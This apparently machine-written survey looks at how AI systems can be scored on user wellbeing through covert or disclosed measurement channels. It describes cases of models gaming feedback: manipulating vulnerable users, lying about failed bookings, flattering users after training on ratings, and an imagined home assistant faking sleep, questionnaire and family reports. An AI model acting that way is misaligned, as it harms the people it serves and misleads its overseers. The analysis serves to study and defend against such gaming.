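# Covert and disclosed measurement channels in evaluating AI by human wellbeing

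## Measurement channels and who is kept from knowing them

Evaluating AI by human wellbeing means judging an AI system by how well its users' lives are going. Chatbot developers mostly rely on quicker measures, collecting ratings of single replies or choices between two replies and training the model to produce more of what people preferred. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, object that what users prefer in the moment may be a poor guide to what benefits them over months. Researchers study the slower effects with diaries and panels of people they follow over time, but the findings usually arrive after the developer has built the model and rarely shape its training or tests.

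Some researchers want to close that gap. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose asking users who opt in how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate language models, then to train them once researchers had validated the measures. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, would combine surveys with behavioural and administrative records under explicit weights, but they warn that the result is not a ready-made reward function.

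When an AI is scored on a person's wellbeing, somebody has a reason to raise the score, and anyone who knows which signals count can raise it without improving the person's life. Keeping the signals secret might prevent this, but it means observing a person who does not know how the observation works. No published evaluator appears to score an AI on secret wellbeing signals, so the evidence comes from related cases that each document one side of the problem: hidden tests in machine learning, economic models of secret scoring rules, covert observation and filming in care, and the wellbeing measures of a deployed chatbot.

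### A home assistant and three channels

Suppose a company installs an AI assistant in the home of an older woman who lives alone. The assistant chats with her, reminds her to take her tablets, orders her shopping and places her calls. Every month the company scores the assistant on her wellbeing, using her answers to a weekly questionnaire, a sleep sensor under her mattress, and reports from her daughter, who lives some distance away. Each of these is a *measurement channel*. The company is the *evaluator*, the party that reads the channels and turns them into a score, and the woman is the *monitored person*. If the company trains or instructs the assistant to raise the score, the assistant is an *optimizing agent*.

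The measuring equipment already exists. Cho, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Older Adults' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Passive Sensors to Measure Loneliness*, put seven types of sensor, including a sleep mattress, into the homes of 17 people in Philadelphia for six months and asked them to fill in a 20-item loneliness questionnaire every week. No AI's score depended on the results. In the imagined home, the assistant's score does depend on such measurements, and the assistant can *game* each channel, meaning it can raise the measure without improving what it is meant to measure. It can bring up the questionnaire when the woman is cheerful because a grandchild has just phoned, and remark beforehand on what a good week it has been. It can talk her out of the late card game she enjoys because the game shortens her recorded sleep by an hour. It can send the daughter pleasant photographs and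 leave out the afternoon her mother spent crying.

A model could learn these tricks without anyone programming them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users. Some users told it, as they might tell a therapist, that they wanted to do something harmful such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. The model had been through safety training and behaved almost faultlessly at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them. When only 2% of users rewarded such replies, it learned to recognise those users from hints in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. The experiment shows that a small vulnerable group can be enough for a model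 to learn this behaviour, but because the users were simulated and their ratings deliberately exploitable, it does not measure how often this would happen with real people.

The woman has reasons to control what the channels reveal. If she admits that she is low, or that she fell, somebody may decide that she can no longer live alone. Ballmer and Gantschnig (2024), in *What does "remaining living at home" really mean?*, heard about this fear from a Swiss focus group of eight people, most of them professionals working with older people. Clients would tell a therapist about a fall and add "But don't tell my doctor!" because they feared having to move to a nursing home. A review, *Factors influencing technology use among low-income older adults*, describes residents who, after a fall, moved about on the floor so that a home monitoring system would not alert their families. Psychiatric patients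 may also have reasons to conceal distress.

*Renegotiating autonomy and safety* (Detels, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the mattress sensor. It followed 21 older adults for more than a year after they received a monitoring system that sent alerts to a designated carer, often a son or daughter. Ordinary movement in bed set off false alarms that woke their children, and several residents unplugged the mattress. Others changed their routines to avoid triggering an alert, or kept using the devices to produce data that would satisfy their carers. The study interviewed a small group and does not estimate how often such behaviour occurs. But the residents had accepted the system willingly and trusted the people who installed it, so initial distrust does not explain their later behaviour.

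People show *reactivity*, often called the Hawthorne effect, when they change their behaviour because they know they are being observed. This need not be gaming. Some of the Philadelphia participants, for example, walked more because of the activity tracker, so their higher step counts reflected real walking.

### Why the evaluator has to measure indirectly

The company cannot avoid all this by measuring her wellbeing directly. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, point out that wellbeing is not directly observable on most definitions. No instrument registers pleasure, for instance, so researchers have to ask people about it. Researchers must rely on proxies, which are measurable things they expect to correlate with wellbeing, and the proxies that are easy to measure are often poor. In one study that Gabriel and colleagues cite, illness accounted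 for only 20% of the variation in the wellbeing people reported, even though health seems like a strong proxy late in life.

Asking her is probably the best single method, but Cho and colleagues note that people forget, shade their answers toward what sounds acceptable, and dislike disclosing negative feelings. Sensors do not depend on her candour, but they record behaviour, and *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) describes the research linking behavioural measures to self-reported wellbeing as limited and inconclusive. For example, good sleep helps mental health, but better mental health also improves sleep. The paper adds that wellbeing changes slowly while an AI system optimizes quickly, so the assistant may have adapted to the proxies long before anyone could see an effect on her life.

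Because each channel errs in its own way, an evaluator will want several, and then has to combine them. A simple rule is

S = 0.5*Q* + 0.3*L* + 0.2*R*

where *Q* is the questionnaire, *L* the sleep record and *R* the daughter's report, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The weights are invented for illustration, but they show how a sum can mislead. If the woman's own answers fall by 10 points while her recorded sleep improves by 20, the score changes by −5 + 6 and goes up. Ruan and colleagues guard against this with floors: whatever the total, an AI system should not ordinarily pass if any important dimension of wellbeing has dropped below a threshold agreed beforehand.

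### Goodhart's law

This problem is known as Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalized the idea to say that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks: as developers tune their systems toward a benchmark, the score increasingly reflects the tuning.

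The measured score can be written as *M* = *W* + *D*, where *W* is the woman's actual wellbeing and *D* is the discrepancy, meaning everything else that moves the score. If nobody is optimising for *M*, a high score is decent evidence of a high *W*. But if the assistant tries many ways of behaving and keeps whichever scores best, the search favours a large *D* as readily as a large *W*, and coaxing a high score out of someone is usually easier than making them less lonely.

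El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how bad this gets depends on the tail of the distribution of *D*, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long tails favour the strong form. Earlier proofs assumed that *W* and *D* were independent, which is doubtful in this home because low mood itself leads her to hide it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the discrepancy have light tails, but they construct a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimization does occur.

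*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and all four could operate in the woman's home:

- **Regressional:** her best questionnaire weeks are partly lucky weeks, so choosing by the score overstates how well she is.
- **Extremal:** eight hours in bed may go with feeling well, but an assistant that pushes for twelve has left the range in which anybody saw that pattern.
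- **Causal:** a person who feels better may sleep longer, but it does not follow that making her sleep longer will make her feel better.
- **Adversarial:** someone with a different aim, such as keeping her home, acts on the measure deliberately.

Secrecy is mainly a remedy for deliberate gaming. Hiding the mattress sensor does not make sleep a better sign of mood. Even against gaming, the value of secrecy is uncertain, and economists have modelled conditions under which *opacity*, meaning deliberate secrecy about how performance will be scored, makes matters worse.

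### Kept from whom, and kept back how far

Whether a measurement channel is covert or disclosed depends on which party is meant. A channel is *covert* toward a party that does not know about it and *disclosed* to a party that has learned of its existence and use. The same mattress sensor can therefore be disclosed to a daughter and covert toward her mother.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) offers a precedent for keeping only the AI ignorant. It describes a simulated world, built at the AI company DeepMind, for studying agents that interfere with their own feedback. The world contains "meters", readings of its true state that are available to whatever supplies the agent's feedback but not to the agent. As far as anyone has shown, a machine has no privacy at stake, and designers routinely hide information from programs. Hiding a sensor from the woman is different because it collects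 data about her from her own bed.

Carers and relatives fall between the two. A paid carer who knows that the company reads sleep data on certain nights may settle the woman more carefully on those nights. The daughter is also a channel. If the assistant saves her a long drive every week and she knows that a poor report could lead to her mother losing it, she may soften her reports. The woman may also want to keep things from her. One Philadelphia participant, asked about sharing the sensor data, said they "might be a little selective about friends, family".

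What the evaluator holds back also varies, and each item gives a different opening to the party that learns it.

| Item the evaluator may hide | What the assistant could do with it | What the woman could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That monitoring takes place | Behave well only under observation | Refuse, unplug the device, or put on a brave face |
| Which signals count | Work on her sleep, her answers or her daughter's impression | Tell her daughter less |
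| The weights | Give up a light signal to gain on a heavy one | Guard the answer most likely to cost her her home |
| The times of reading | Hold back upsetting news until the reading is over | Prepare for the day |

The arrangement in the first row is the worst for her, because she cannot refuse monitoring that she has never heard of. Hiding only the times is much less bad, because she can still know that the company reads her sleep on some nights, and why, and decide whether to accept that. This is *partial disclosure*, which means telling people that monitoring takes place and what its limits are, while withholding some details.

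### Leakage

It is hard to tell the woman about a channel and keep it from the assistant, because she talks to the assistant all day. Suppose the company tells her, but not the assistant, about the mattress sensor. One morning she mentions that she slept badly and hopes the people who read the mattress data will not ring her daughter. The assistant now knows that the channel exists and what it measures, and has a good guess at who receives the results. It could also find out if she asks it to explain the consent form, or if her daughter mentions the sensor during a call. *Leakage* occurs when a person's knowledge of a channel reaches the AI that the channel helps to score. To keep the assistant ignorant, an evaluator must either keep the woman ignorant too or ask her to keep a secret in her own home from something she may regard as company.

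The assistant may instead know about a channel that the company has hidden from the woman. If she asks, the assistant must tell her, decline to answer or deceive her.

The conflict disappears when the AI has no access to what she was told. A system that controls the heating and lighting, with no microphone and no view of her messages, can remain ignorant of the measurement even if she knows everything about it. An assistant can also remain ignorant if its work ends before she is told. For example, the company might freeze the model, finish the trial, and only then tell her about a follow-up questionnaire and ask her to answer it. If the assistant stays in the house, the company could try to filter talk of monitoring out of its input and memory, but this protects the secret only as well as the filter works. If the times of the readings are drawn at random and she isn't told them, they stay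 secret even if she repeats every word of the consent form.

None of this helps if the hidden channel feeds the assistant's training. Williams and colleagues' model learned which users would reward bad advice by trying replies and receiving ratings, without being told. An assistant rewarded partly on sleep data could likewise learn that keeping her in bed increases its reward, even with no information about the sensor. A secret measure is safer as a *held-out test*, which the developer keeps from the system during building and training and uses only to check it. Kumar and colleagues similarly distinguish between the true measure of success, which the agent normally neither sees nor learns from, and the feedback that trains it, which they assume the agent can always influence.

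### Four questions to ask of any case

We can compare cases as different as a coding test and a camera in a bedroom by asking what the evaluator hid, from whom, on whose authority, and for how long. The distinctions of content and party cover the first two questions.

It matters who authorised the secrecy, because the same information can be withheld under very different permissions. The woman might have agreed in advance not to know the reading times. Her daughter might have consented for her, with or without the legal power to do so, or the company might have decided alone. Existing proposals for wellbeing scoring lean toward openness. Anderson and colleagues take seriously the objection that long-term measurement invites surveillance, so they propose follow-ups that are opt-in and minimal. They also want providers to disclose what each mode of an assistant is optimized for. Ruan and colleagues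 want weights and thresholds set openly and with the people affected, not by the deploying organisation alone. An evaluator that kept its weights secret would have to explain why that process should not apply.

How long the company waits to tell her determines what she can still do about it. If it tells her after a month, she can object, ask it to delete the record, or explain that her neighbours' building work caused the week of broken sleep. If it never tells her, a misreading of that week may never be corrected, and may count toward a decision about where she lives.

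## How the wellbeing of ChatGPT users has been measured

In late 2024, OpenAI set out with the MIT Media Lab to learn whether ChatGPT affected its users' emotional wellbeing. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations, received 4,076 replies to a survey that popped up in ChatGPT, and followed 981 people through a 28-day randomized trial. The trial participants knew that researchers were studying them, but the people whose conversations were classified may not have.

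The researchers used the results to understand how people use ChatGPT, and they do not report training it on those results. The study therefore measured wellbeing without optimizing for it, so it shows fairly clearly what each channel can detect before anyone has a reason to game it.

### How the classifiers work

Each classifier is a short written question that a language model answers about a piece of conversation. The 25 classifiers are divided into two tiers. Five cover broad themes in a conversation: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. The other twenty are more specific. Twelve of these are about what the user writes, such as whether the user is seeking comfort, six are about the chatbot's messages, and two are about an exchange between them. For "Pet Name", the question is whether the chatbot has used a name such as "honey" or "sweetie",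 and the model answers yes, no or unsure.

Each specific classifier in the second tier belongs to one or more of the broad classifiers in the first, and it runs only if at least one of them returns a yes. Otherwise the program records a no. This saves a lot of computation, because most conversations have little emotional content, but a miss in the first tier also causes a miss in the second. Suppose a widower asks for a dinner recipe for one every evening and never mentions how he feels. The loneliness classifier may well return a no, and the program may then never check whether the chatbot has started calling him "dear".

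Long conversations create the opposite error. In the trial, the classifiers judged messages one at a time, and a single yes marked the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly answered yes to 1% of messages, independently of one another, a conversation of 100 messages would have a 63% chance of a false mark. Phang and colleagues tested a correction that asks how likely a small random sample of the messages would be to contain a marked one:

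score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here *N* is the number of messages judged, *m* the number marked, *K* the size of the sample, and C(*a*, *b*) the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With *K* = 5, one marked message gives a score of 1 in a five-message conversation but 0.25 in a twenty-message one. The correction lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to those of lighter users, but the heaviest users still showed more emotional cues.

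On the platform, such cues came mostly from a few people. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, a typical classifier flagged fewer than 1% of conversations for most users, but more than half for a small number. Averaging over all users would mostly hide this group.

### How far the sources agreed, and what each can miss

Phang and colleagues checked the classifiers against survey answers from about 400 heavy users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations marked for affection, for seeking support and for treating the chatbot as human. This is encouraging, but it compares group averages and does not show how often a classifier is right about a particular person. None of the survey's eleven questions asked people how lonely they were or how their lives were going. Most were about ChatGPT, such as whether a change in its voice would upset them. The survey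 and classifier results therefore agreed on attachment to the chatbot, which is related to wellbeing but distinct from it.

There is better evidence on how accurately a language model can label single messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to apply 28 labels to 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. On a sample of 560 messages that the researchers also labelled, the model's agreement with them was 0.566, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.613, so they too often disagreed about what a message showed. The model also saw only three earlier messages with each one, which is little context for identifying a false belief that develops over thousands of messages.

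The survey also had gaps. It appeared only on the ChatGPT website, although the study focused on the spoken mode, which was at first available only on phones. People chose whether to answer, and some may not have known the answer. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, and found that most had begun with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones without noticing. One realised this only when a conversation upset them.

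Unlike the other two sources, the trial could test causes. Researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a warm and expressive voice or a formal voice, and to one of three kinds of daily task. They used established questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The trial found no clear sign that voice draws people into emotional use, although in an early sample of ordinary traffic most classifiers had fired three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. In the trial, the chatbot's own messages set off the classifiers more often in text. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional engagement choose voice, which the classifiers alone could not have distinguished from an effect of voice itself.

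The trial has weaknesses as a measure of wellbeing. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished it, and the researchers paid them to use ChatGPT every day. On average, they ended the month less lonely but socialising less. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, we cannot tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, or whether weeks of answering questions about loneliness had some effect. Comparisons between the assigned groups are more reliable, since everyone in them knew about the study.

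In the trial, participants who began with the least social contact tended to improve and those with the most tended to decline, as one would expect if some people first answered during an unusual week. A company that scored its assistant on improvement among its most isolated users could therefore credit the assistant with improvement it did not cause.

### What users were told

Trial participants gave explicit consent, and an ethics board approved the trial. On the platform, OpenAI protected users mainly by automating the analysis. According to the paper's privacy appendix, no employee read the conversations, and the study stored only the classifiers' labels. But OpenAI linked those labels to internal user identifiers so that it could follow the heavy users for three months and match their labels to their survey answers. The appendix refers to OpenAI's data policy but does not describe any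 message telling users that a program was checking their conversations for loneliness or dependence.

OpenAI's privacy policy at the time listed research and improving its services among the uses of personal data. That wording is broad enough to cover the study, but users who read it would have had no reason to expect this kind of analysis. Users in Vecchione and colleagues' study often expected more privacy than the law gives them.

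Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, whereas Facebook altered people's news feeds for its emotion study without asking them. They did not think observation needed the same permission. A user might disagree, since a label such as "potentially dependent" is sensitive whether or not anybody has changed what the chatbot says.

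OpenAI published the classifier prompts, so outsiders can inspect the method, criticise it and run it on their own data. But individual users could not learn from the prompts whether OpenAI had applied the method to them. The channel was therefore covert, on OpenAI's own authority, toward users who had not heard of the study, and it probably still is for many of them.

Publishing the prompts also has a drawback if a developer trains a model on the scores. Eight of the twenty specific classifiers depend at least partly on what the chatbot writes. The model could improve its "Pet Name" score by dropping the word "honey", which might be a real improvement. But it could also learn to lower the loneliness score by changing the subject whenever a user mentions being lonely.

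### What European law requires

Publishing a paper does not by itself meet an organisation's duties to users in the European Union under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from a person, such as survey answers or messages to a chatbot. At that time, the organisation must tell the person who it is, what it will use the data for and on what legal basis, how long it will keep them, and what rights the person has. If it later wants to use the data for a new purpose, it must tell the person beforehand. The only exception is for information the person already has, so research is not exempt.

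A general reference to research is probably not enough. In their transparency guidelines, the European data protection authorities give "We may use your personal data for research purposes" as an example of poor practice, because a reader cannot tell what kind of research it means.

Article 14 covers data that an organisation does not collect from the person concerned, such as a daughter's reports about her mother. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that it also covers data that an organisation generates itself, so it probably applies to the labels that a classifier attaches to a user. The organisation must normally inform the person within a month. Article 14 makes an exception for research where informing everyone would take disproportionate effort, but the organisation must then protect people in other ways, including by making the information public. OpenAI's publication of its method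 might count toward that requirement, but it would not settle whether OpenAI has met its duty to inform users about the messages themselves, which Article 13 governs.

Since 2 August 2026, a separate rule in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required those who deploy an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The Act's definition covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The classifiers that OpenAI ran on its platform read text, including transcripts of spoken conversations. In guidance on the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, the European Commission treats the analysis of written text as outside the definition and the analysis of how a person types as inside it.

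The duty therefore depends on the channel, not on how much it reveals. If a company infers from the tremor in a woman's voice that she is sad, the AI Act requires it to tell her. If it infers the same thing from a transcript of her words, only the GDPR applies. A mattress sensor that counts hours of sleep would also fall outside the rule, but one that inferred low mood from her breathing or heart rate would probably fall within it.

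### When user feedback becomes a training target

A thumbs-up button is a disclosed channel, at least in the sense that the user presses it knowingly. In 2024, before the best-known failure of training on such ratings, Williams and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Besides the therapy conversations described earlier, they tested a chatbot whose ticket-booking tool fails. The simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

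The researchers then tried to fix the problem by having a second language model screen out conversations that looked harmful before training on the rest. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of making the booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the therapy conversations, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful advice, yet it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. An extra check can push a model toward behaviour that the check doesn't cover. The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either, because in it the model almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

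In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The ratings were probably one of several causes, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

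OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But the trial judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training, so a favourable result was to be expected whether the model had become more helpful or only more pleasing. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery that could confirm it. The company released the update because the trial users had reacted well, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

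The testers had no precise measure, but their judgment was the only channel that training had not already shaped. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release on such evidence even when the metrics look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, the company also promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help with advice that users like at first but later find disappointing, although people can stay satisfied for a long time with something that is bad for them.

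### Emotional reliance as a safety measure

Later in 2025 OpenAI began to measure *emotional reliance*, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show possible signs of heightened attachment. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

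OpenAI warns that such rare cases are hard to count. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of overly attached users and wrongly flag only 1% of the others. Among a million users, 1,500 would be overly attached. The detector would find 1,350 of them but also flag nearly 10,000 people who were not, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. The same problem affects any rare condition. Such a detector might still be useful for following a trend, provided its errors stay roughly constant, but it would be a poor basis for decisions about individuals.

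OpenAI reported large improvements from a new version of its GPT-5 model. On a set of difficult conversations, its automated graders found that 97% of replies complied with its guidelines on emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies. These results are hard to compare because they use different baselines. OpenAI also uses the same detailed guides to teach the model and to track its performance, and a model should do well against guides it has learned from. The clinicians are more independent, though they agreed with one another on only 71–77% of replies across the mental health topics they rated.

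These scores measure the chatbot's replies, not the user's wellbeing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* defines its emotional reliance test as a check that the model does not produce content that breaks company policy on unhealthy dependence. A lonely user could receive a compliant reply every evening and still speak to nobody else. In OpenAI's published example of a good reply, the chatbot tells a user who prefers it to real people that they deserve human connection too, then asks what makes talking to it feel better. Platformer pointed out that this question invites the user to keep talking and compliment the chatbot.

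Since then OpenAI has moved from testing single replies to testing long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update, gives the main new model a score of 0.961 for emotional reliance, against 0.989 for its predecessor, not a statistically significant difference. The self-harm score fell significantly, from 0.967 to 0.901, but tests with live users showed no increase in bad replies. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy. Either result could mislead, because the simulated users are deliberately difficult and the live tests may include few people in serious trouble.

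Scores on such tests have also risen for speech. In OpenAI's tests using synthetic prompts written to provoke bad replies, the Advanced Voice Mode that Phang and colleagues had studied scored 0.72 for emotional reliance, and the newer GPT-Live-1 model scored 0.91. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement for users under 18, after OpenAI trained the model not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The card also cautions that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests can show. The same limit might apply to tests that simulate lonely teenagers, if the model can tell that the teenagers are not real.

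### Would a follow-up survive being trained on?

None of these scores measures how a user is doing a month later. Anderson and colleagues propose measuring this through the opt-in follow-ups described earlier, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale alongside questions about the decision or habit the user had discussed. They accept that the answers will be sparse and noisy, but argue that developers otherwise optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits.

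The delay removes the easiest way to game a rating. A flattering reply may get a thumbs-up within seconds, but two weeks later the user may have acted on its bad advice and regretted it. The answers would be better evidence than any rating given during the conversation, as long as developers use them only for evaluation.

The case for later ratings is less clear once a developer trains on them. In one environment built by Williams and colleagues, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings afterwards if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to encourage these users and leave out the risks. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, and the conversation had only two steps. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. They attribute this to the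 limits of their training method and expect manipulation over longer horizons to become more effective as methods improve.

A model could also raise the score by influencing who answers. Suppose half of the users have a wellbeing of 80 out of 100 and half have 40, so the true average is 60. If 60% of the first group answer the follow-up but only 20% of the second do, the measured average will be 70. The model could cause this by mentioning the survey warmly to cheerful users and not at all to the others. The developer cannot require everyone to reply, because the follow-up has to be voluntary, but it could send the invitations outside the chat and compare the people who answered with those who did not.

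Most conversations would never receive a follow-up, so Anderson and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, and rewarding the assistant based on that prediction. This would give the developer far more training data. But it would also remove much of the protection that comes from waiting two weeks, because the assistant would be trained to raise the score of a predictor that reads the conversation as it happens. For instance, if people who thank the assistant tend to report better outcomes, the assistant may learn to elicit thanks.

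A follow-up could probably stay informative for longer if the developer trained on some of the evidence and held out the rest as a test. The held-out evidence would have to be of a different kind, such as an interview by someone outside the company or, with the user's permission, a report from a friend. Holding out a random group of users would not be enough, because an assistant that had learned to coax high answers on the Satisfaction with Life Scale would coax them from that group too. If questionnaire scores rose from one version to the next but the interviews showed no change, the developer would have reason to suspect gaming. Users could know from the start that some of them will be invited to an interview, even if they don't know when or what it will cover.

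## Models of secret scoring rules: when secrecy reduces gaming and when it backfires

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not tell which part the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces this argument from Bentham to modern league tables. For example, after *U.S. News* published the weights in its ranking of American law schools, some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their median test score, or created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figure.

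Economists and computer scientists have since modeled when hiding such weights would help. Their answers conflict, mostly because they assume different things about what the scored party knows and how it responds to uncertainty.

### Scoring one channel in five

A toy model, invented here, shows how secrecy can work. Suppose the home assistant gains 10 points if the channel that the company scores shows the woman doing well, and nothing otherwise. Real care takes 6 points' worth of effort and improves the reading on every channel. Faking the reading on one channel takes 2 points' worth. If the company scores a single channel and the assistant knows which, faking nets 10 − 2 = 8 and care nets 10 − 6 = 4, so the assistant fakes.

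Now suppose the company collects five channels but secretly scores only one, chosen at random. Faking one channel gives the assistant a one-in-five chance of 10 points, an average gain of 2, against a loss of 2. Faking all five guarantees 10 points, against a loss of 10. Either way the assistant's net gain is zero, while care still gives it a net gain of 4.

More generally, let success be worth *V*, care cost *c* and each fake cost *f*, and let the company draw one of *n* channels. Faking *k* of them nets on average

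*k*(*V*/*n* − *f*)

which is largest when the assistant fakes either all the channels or none. Care is therefore the best choice when *V* > *c* and *nf* > *c*. In words, success must be worth more than care costs, and faking every channel must cost more than caring. With these numbers four channels would be enough, and three would leave the assistant indifferent.

The result is fragile. A single trick may fake several channels at once. If the assistant persuades the woman to tell everyone that she is fine, both her questionnaire and her daughter's report improve. Care may also improve only some channels. If it improved three of the five, the assistant would gain 6 points on average and lose 6 by providing care, so it would have no reason to provide it. Finally, if the assistant believes that the company will pick the questionnaire with a probability above 60%, it expects to net more by faking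 the questionnaire alone than by providing care.

The company also has to redraw the channel each time. If it kept the same channel, an assistant that saw its monthly results could fake one channel at a time and identify the drawn one within four months.

This arrangement reduces the woman's privacy, because the company collects five streams of data about her and uses only one. It could collect less by making the draw first and switching on only the chosen device, but then she or the assistant might notice which device was on. Interviews are easier to keep secret, since the company can decide afterwards whether to talk to the daughter, a neighbour or a nurse.

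If the company has already collected all five channels, it may not need secrecy. It could announce that each channel is worth 2 points and add up the points. Faking would still net nothing and care would still net 4. The draw discourages faking because it makes all five channels matter instead of one, and secrecy is useful only because it lets the company read one channel and get the effect of reading five. This saves a lot of work if each reading takes an expert several hours, but it is hardly worth the trouble if a program reads the sensor automatically.

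### Two tasks and an agent that dislikes risk

Ederer and colleagues study a harder case, in which the evaluator can measure everything and could reward it all openly. In their model, a principal sets the pay and an agent does the work. In the woman's home, the principal would be the company and the agent would be the assistant, whose two tasks are to provide companionship and to help her sleep regular hours.

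One task is cheaper for the agent than the other, and only the agent knows which. If it puts effort *a* into the cheaper task and *b* into the dearer one, its total cost is

½(*a* + *λb*)²

where *λ* is at least 1. When *λ* is 1.25, a unit of effort on the dearer task counts for 1.25 units on the cheaper one. The principal wants both tasks done, and its benefit is a weighted average of the smaller and the larger effort, with a weight *δ* on the smaller one for every 1 on the larger. A high *δ* means that plenty of conversation cannot make up for ruined sleep. The principal sees each effort only through a measurement with some random error.

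If the principal publishes a formula that pays the same rate for both tasks, the agent does only the easier one. Paying *λ* times as much for the harder task would correct this, but the principal doesn't know which task that is. Ederer and colleagues prove that even letting agents choose among several published simple linear contracts cannot get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks. A contract that pays extra for sleep, to attract agents who find it hard, is even more attractive to agents who find it easy, and they would take it and work only on sleep.

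The secret scheme uses a coin toss. The principal pays a rate *β* for one task and *kβ* for the other, where *k* is a number between −1 and 1, and the coin decides which task gets the higher rate. The agent knows both rates and the odds but has to choose its efforts before learning how the coin fell. An agent that neglects one task now runs the risk that the neglected task is the one that pays. If it dislikes risk, it can insure itself by doing some of both. As long as it does some of both, its efforts satisfy two equations:

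*a* + *λb* = *β*(1 + *k*) / (*λ* + 1)

*a* − *b* = ln[(*λ* − *k*) / (1 − *kλ*)] / [*rβ*(1 − *k*)]

The first determines the total effort and the second determines the gap between the tasks. The agent's risk aversion, *r*, is in the denominator, so the gap widens as *r* falls. The table shows the results for *λ* = 1.25, *β* = 2.25 and *k* = 0, which means only one of the two tasks pays anything.

| Aversion to risk (*r*) | Effort on the cheaper task | Effort on the dearer task |
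|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.720 | 0.224 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 1.125 | 0 |

In the last row the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average pay, and the two equations no longer apply. Each unit of effort earns 1.125 on average on either task, so the agent has no reason to work on the harder one. Ederer and colleagues confirm that a risk-neutral agent responds to the coin toss as it would to a published formula that pays the same rate for both tasks.

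With a risk-averse agent, the coin toss can do better than any choice of published linear contracts. Ederer and colleagues prove this for three extreme situations, provided that the principal cares enough about balance:

- One task is only very slightly cheaper than the other, so a little risk is enough to even out the agent's efforts.
- The agent is extremely averse to risk and the measurements are very precise.
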